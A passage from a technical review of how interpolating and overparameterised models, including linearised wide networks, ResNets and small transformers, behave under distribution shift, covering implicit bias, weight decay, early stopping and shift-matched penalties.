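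The same penalty is best under every shift that leaves the average variance of the inputs unchanged. Tripuraneni and colleagues present this as another benefit of overparameterisation, but it depends as much on the assumption about the signal as on overparameterisation. In the shared example, where the signal lies in the strong directions, the best penalty changes with the shift.

With a limited number of features, the best penalty depends on the shift even for these signals. In calculations with a noise variance of 1 and fewer features than samples, the best penalty was much larger under hard shifts than on the training distribution. The error never rose with added features when Tripuraneni and colleagues tuned the penalty on the test distribution. When they tuned it on the training distribution, the error still peaked under hard shifts, though no longer at p = n.

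### Wide networks in the lazy regime

Training a real network also changes its first layer. If the network is very wide, however, each weight may need to move only slightly to fit the data. This is the lazy regime, and a first-order expansion around the starting weights w₀ then describes the network well:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)ᵀ(w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x), taken with respect to the weights, acts as a fixed list of features, and the prediction is linear in the change of weights. Let G be the matrix with one such gradient per training example in its rows, and f₀ the network's initial predictions on those examples. Gradient descent on the squared error of this linear model converges to

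w₀ + Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹(y − f₀).

This is the pseudo-inverse formula again. Training finds the smallest change of weights that fits every label.

Hao and Zhang use this model for two-layer ReLU networks. They prove that the excess risk can tend to zero while the worst-case risk diverges for disturbances of any fixed length a, as they had shown for linear interpolants. Up to constants, their lower bound on the worst-case risk is a²σ²nc/l², where l is the total variance of the inputs and c is the part in weak directions. If nearly all the variance is in weak directions, the bound becomes a²σ²n/c, the same rate as in linear regression.

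The theorem requires far larger networks and input dimensions than are common in practice. The input dimension must grow faster than n, and the number of hidden units must grow faster than the square of the input dimension. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, the square of which is about 9.4 million, and the dataset has more training images than pixel values per image. Hao and Zhang's example has n² input dimensions and eⁿ hidden units, and the lower bound grows only like n^(1/5). The bound on the ordinary excess risk contains a term σ²n^(−1/8), which, ignoring constants, is a tenth of the noise variance even at 100 million samples.

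Both risks in the theorem are those of the linearised network, and the theorem assumes that a small change to the starting weights can represent the true function. The result therefore shows that the conflict between accuracy and robustness persists in a model that is nonlinear in its inputs, but it does not cover networks that learn new features.

### Many parameters or many input dimensions

Mallinar and colleagues tested whether their predictions for linear models about which shifts help also hold for fully trained neural networks. Their networks had three hidden layers of 512 or 2,048 ReLU units each, so even the smallest had more than half a million weights. They drew 200 Gaussian training inputs with either 20 or 2,000 dimensions, gave them noisy linear labels, and trained without an explicit penalty until the squared training error was below 0.000005.

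The i-th training variance was 1/(i ln³(i + 1)). One test distribution had a steeper spectrum, with the exponent of the logarithm raised to 4, which increases the largest variance and shrinks all the others. The other had a flatter spectrum, with the exponent lowered to 2, which does the reverse. With 2,000 input dimensions, the networks behaved much like the linear interpolant: the steeper spectrum reduced the error and the flatter one increased it. With 20 dimensions, both shifts increased the error, but the steeper spectrum increased it less. Network width did not change either pattern.

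A further experiment used 400 samples and either 200 or 4,000 input dimensions. The test distribution doubled the ten largest variances and cut the rest to a tenth. The networks benefited from this shift with 4,000 dimensions but not clearly with 200. Ordinary least squares would have benefited in both cases. With 200 dimensions, every direction contributes equally to its fitted noise, so the shift would reduce that noise to (10 × 2 + 190 × 0.1)/200, or about a fifth, of its original level. The low-dimensional networks therefore behave differently from linear regression in general, not only from the formula for interpolation. This is possibly because a network with few input dimensions has to bend its function sharply between training points to fit their noise, which a linear model cannot do.

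Mallinar and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs after flipping between 10% and 90% of the labels. The network has about 11.7 million parameters, or 234 per photograph, but only 0.06 input dimensions per photograph. Blur and pixel noise both raised its error, though blur raised it less. Blur had lowered the error in the linear experiments, which used at most 2,000 photographs.

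These results suggest that input dimension, more than the number of parameters, determines whether a network responds to shifts as the linear interpolant does. The evidence is strongest for the synthetic data, where width and input dimension varied separately. The ResNet comparison changes the architecture, the number of classes and the sample size at once, so training the same network on 500 photographs would have been a cleaner test.

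In the random-feature results, extra features reduce the error that comes from the random first layer, and their nonlinear remainders can absorb label noise even when d is smaller than n. The extra features do not add weak input directions, so the error cannot fall below E, the error of a ridge fit on the original inputs. Neither the theory nor the experiments support the inference, from parameter counts alone, that doubling a network's width has the same effect as doubling the number of input dimensions.

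### Which solution training finds

Outside the lazy regime, training a network to fit its data exactly does not necessarily produce an interpolant of small Euclidean norm. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, illustrate this with diagonal linear networks, which compute a linear function but build each coefficient from products of weights. Gradient descent favours interpolants with a small sum of absolute coefficients when the starting weights are small, and interpolants with a small Euclidean norm when they are large.

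The choice of norm can matter more than the training error. For noiseless data and a sparse signal, Kur and colleagues construct a family of norms in which one parameter determines whether the interpolant recovers the true coefficients or does no better than the zero vector. They use such results to study grokking, in which the test error drops long after the training error nears zero.

They do not test a distribution shift, but their inputs have the same variance in every direction, so their prediction error is also the parameter error. For the Euclidean norm with noisy labels, they find that leaving some training error reduces the parameter error, in line with the earlier result that the best penalty for recovery is positive. With sparse signals and norms whose exponent lies between 1 and 2, fitting the noisy labels exactly can instead improve recovery. Whether an explicit penalty helps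 recovery therefore depends on the norm that training already favours.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies classification by two-layer ReLU networks that learn features. The inputs form k clusters in d dimensions, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. Earlier theorems show that once gradient descent with very small steps has made the logistic loss low enough, the weights converge in direction to a candidate for the maximum-margin solution. That solution minimizes the norm of all the network's weights together, subject to the usual margin condition.

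Frei and colleagues prove that every such candidate classifies new inputs well, given slightly more than k training examples. They also prove that a disturbance much shorter than √d changes the class each candidate predicts, although another two-layer ReLU network can withstand disturbances of order √d. A single disturbance changes the prediction for nearly all inputs of a class, and for every network trained this way, because it depends only on the distribution of the data.

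A linear classifier has a similar weakness. For k perpendicular centres, the maximum-margin linear separator has a weight vector proportional to the sum of the centres, each multiplied by its label, and its boundary is only √(d/k) from each centre. A rule that picks the nearest centre would leave a distance of about √(d/2). With 100 clusters, the linear boundary is about seven times closer to the centres. A ReLU network could follow the nearest-centre rule, but training favours a solution with smaller weights.

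The theorem holds at any width, so adding parameters does not remove the problem. It requires no label noise and allows more samples than input dimensions, so the cause differs from the stored noise in Hao and Zhang's results. However, its constants require the dimension to be very large relative to the number of clusters. With perpendicular centres and tight clusters (a standard deviation of 1/√d per coordinate), the theorem covers at most 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions. If the clusters are as wide as the theorem permits, it requires about 1.4 million dimensions even for two clusters.

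### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay, the usual explicit penalty for neural networks, shrinks the weights a little at every training step. It can matter a great deal under shift when several rules fit the training distribution equally well. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports an example with small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 one-layer models learned a rule based on the first symbol, which was right on only about 55% of the shifted test data. With weight decay, all of them learned a rule based on equal counts. Two-layer models also reached high accuracy on the shifted data more reliably with weight decay. The models that learned the poor rule could still do well on the training distribution, so validation on that distribution would not have revealed the problem.

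Early stopping also limits how closely a model fits its labels, but it may help large networks less than the theory of small ones suggests. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) finds that large, deep image networks perform best on test data after fitting all the noisy labels, and that stopping earlier brings no visible improvement. Existing theory for shallow networks predicts that stopping earlier does help in the regimes it covers. However, the paper's tests use the training distribution. In the shared example, tuning the penalty also brings almost no improvement on that distribution, but a large one under some shifts. Early stopping could therefore still help a network under shift even if it brings no improvement on the training distribution.

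Performance on clean data is also an unreliable basis for choosing between trained networks. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained many versions of three image networks on CIFAR-10, varying weight decay, learning rate and other settings. They examined which quantities, computed before any shifted test, predict the drop in accuracy on corrupted and perturbed images. Measures that predicted the drop from training to clean test images did not reliably predict the drop on corrupted and perturbed images.

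The sharpness of the solution (how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly) and the gradient of the network with respect to its inputs were among the better individual predictors of the drop in accuracy. In a linear model, that gradient is the coefficient vector. But Nakai and colleagues point out that a small drop can also mean that a network does badly on both sets, so these measures do not necessarily select the most accurate network.

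### Matching the penalty to the shift

Weight decay penalises a network's weights in the same way whatever disturbance is expected. In *The Matching Principle*, Rajput (2026) proposes penalising how far the network's internal representation moves when its input changes in ways that should not affect the label. If the user knows the directions of these changes, the penalty can concentrate on them. Otherwise, it covers all directions equally.

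Rajput proves that, in a linear model, an even penalty always reduces the movement, while a penalty that misses a direction of change leaves some movement no matter how strong the penalty is. The amount of movement does not measure prediction error, since an infinitely strong even penalty removes all movement by setting every coefficient to zero, which also discards the signal.

The experiments do measure accuracy. On images with artificial corruptions (ImageNet-C, at medium severity), an even penalty raised it from 82.9% to 87.2%. A more controlled test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, added strong noise along 16 known directions:

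| Treatment | Accuracy on disturbed images |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| Wrong directions | 44.1% |
| All directions evenly | 65.5% |
| Matching directions | 75.8% |

This ordering fits the linear case, in which shrinkage helps most along the directions that gain variance at test. However, the figures come from blocking the chosen directions completely, using knowledge a user would rarely have. In separate runs, a trainable penalty on the matching directions raised accuracy from 44.0% to 64.6%. Rajput leaves open whether such a penalty can achieve the full effect of blocking.

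Across seven application areas, some penalty of this family improved on unpenalised training in all 15 main comparisons, but the type of penalty that did so varied. Results against other robust methods were mixed. On CIFAR-10 with random noise, the matched penalty reached 73.8%, compared with 62.2% for adversarial training. With worst-case disturbances, the matched penalty reached 16.6% and adversarial training 44.6%.
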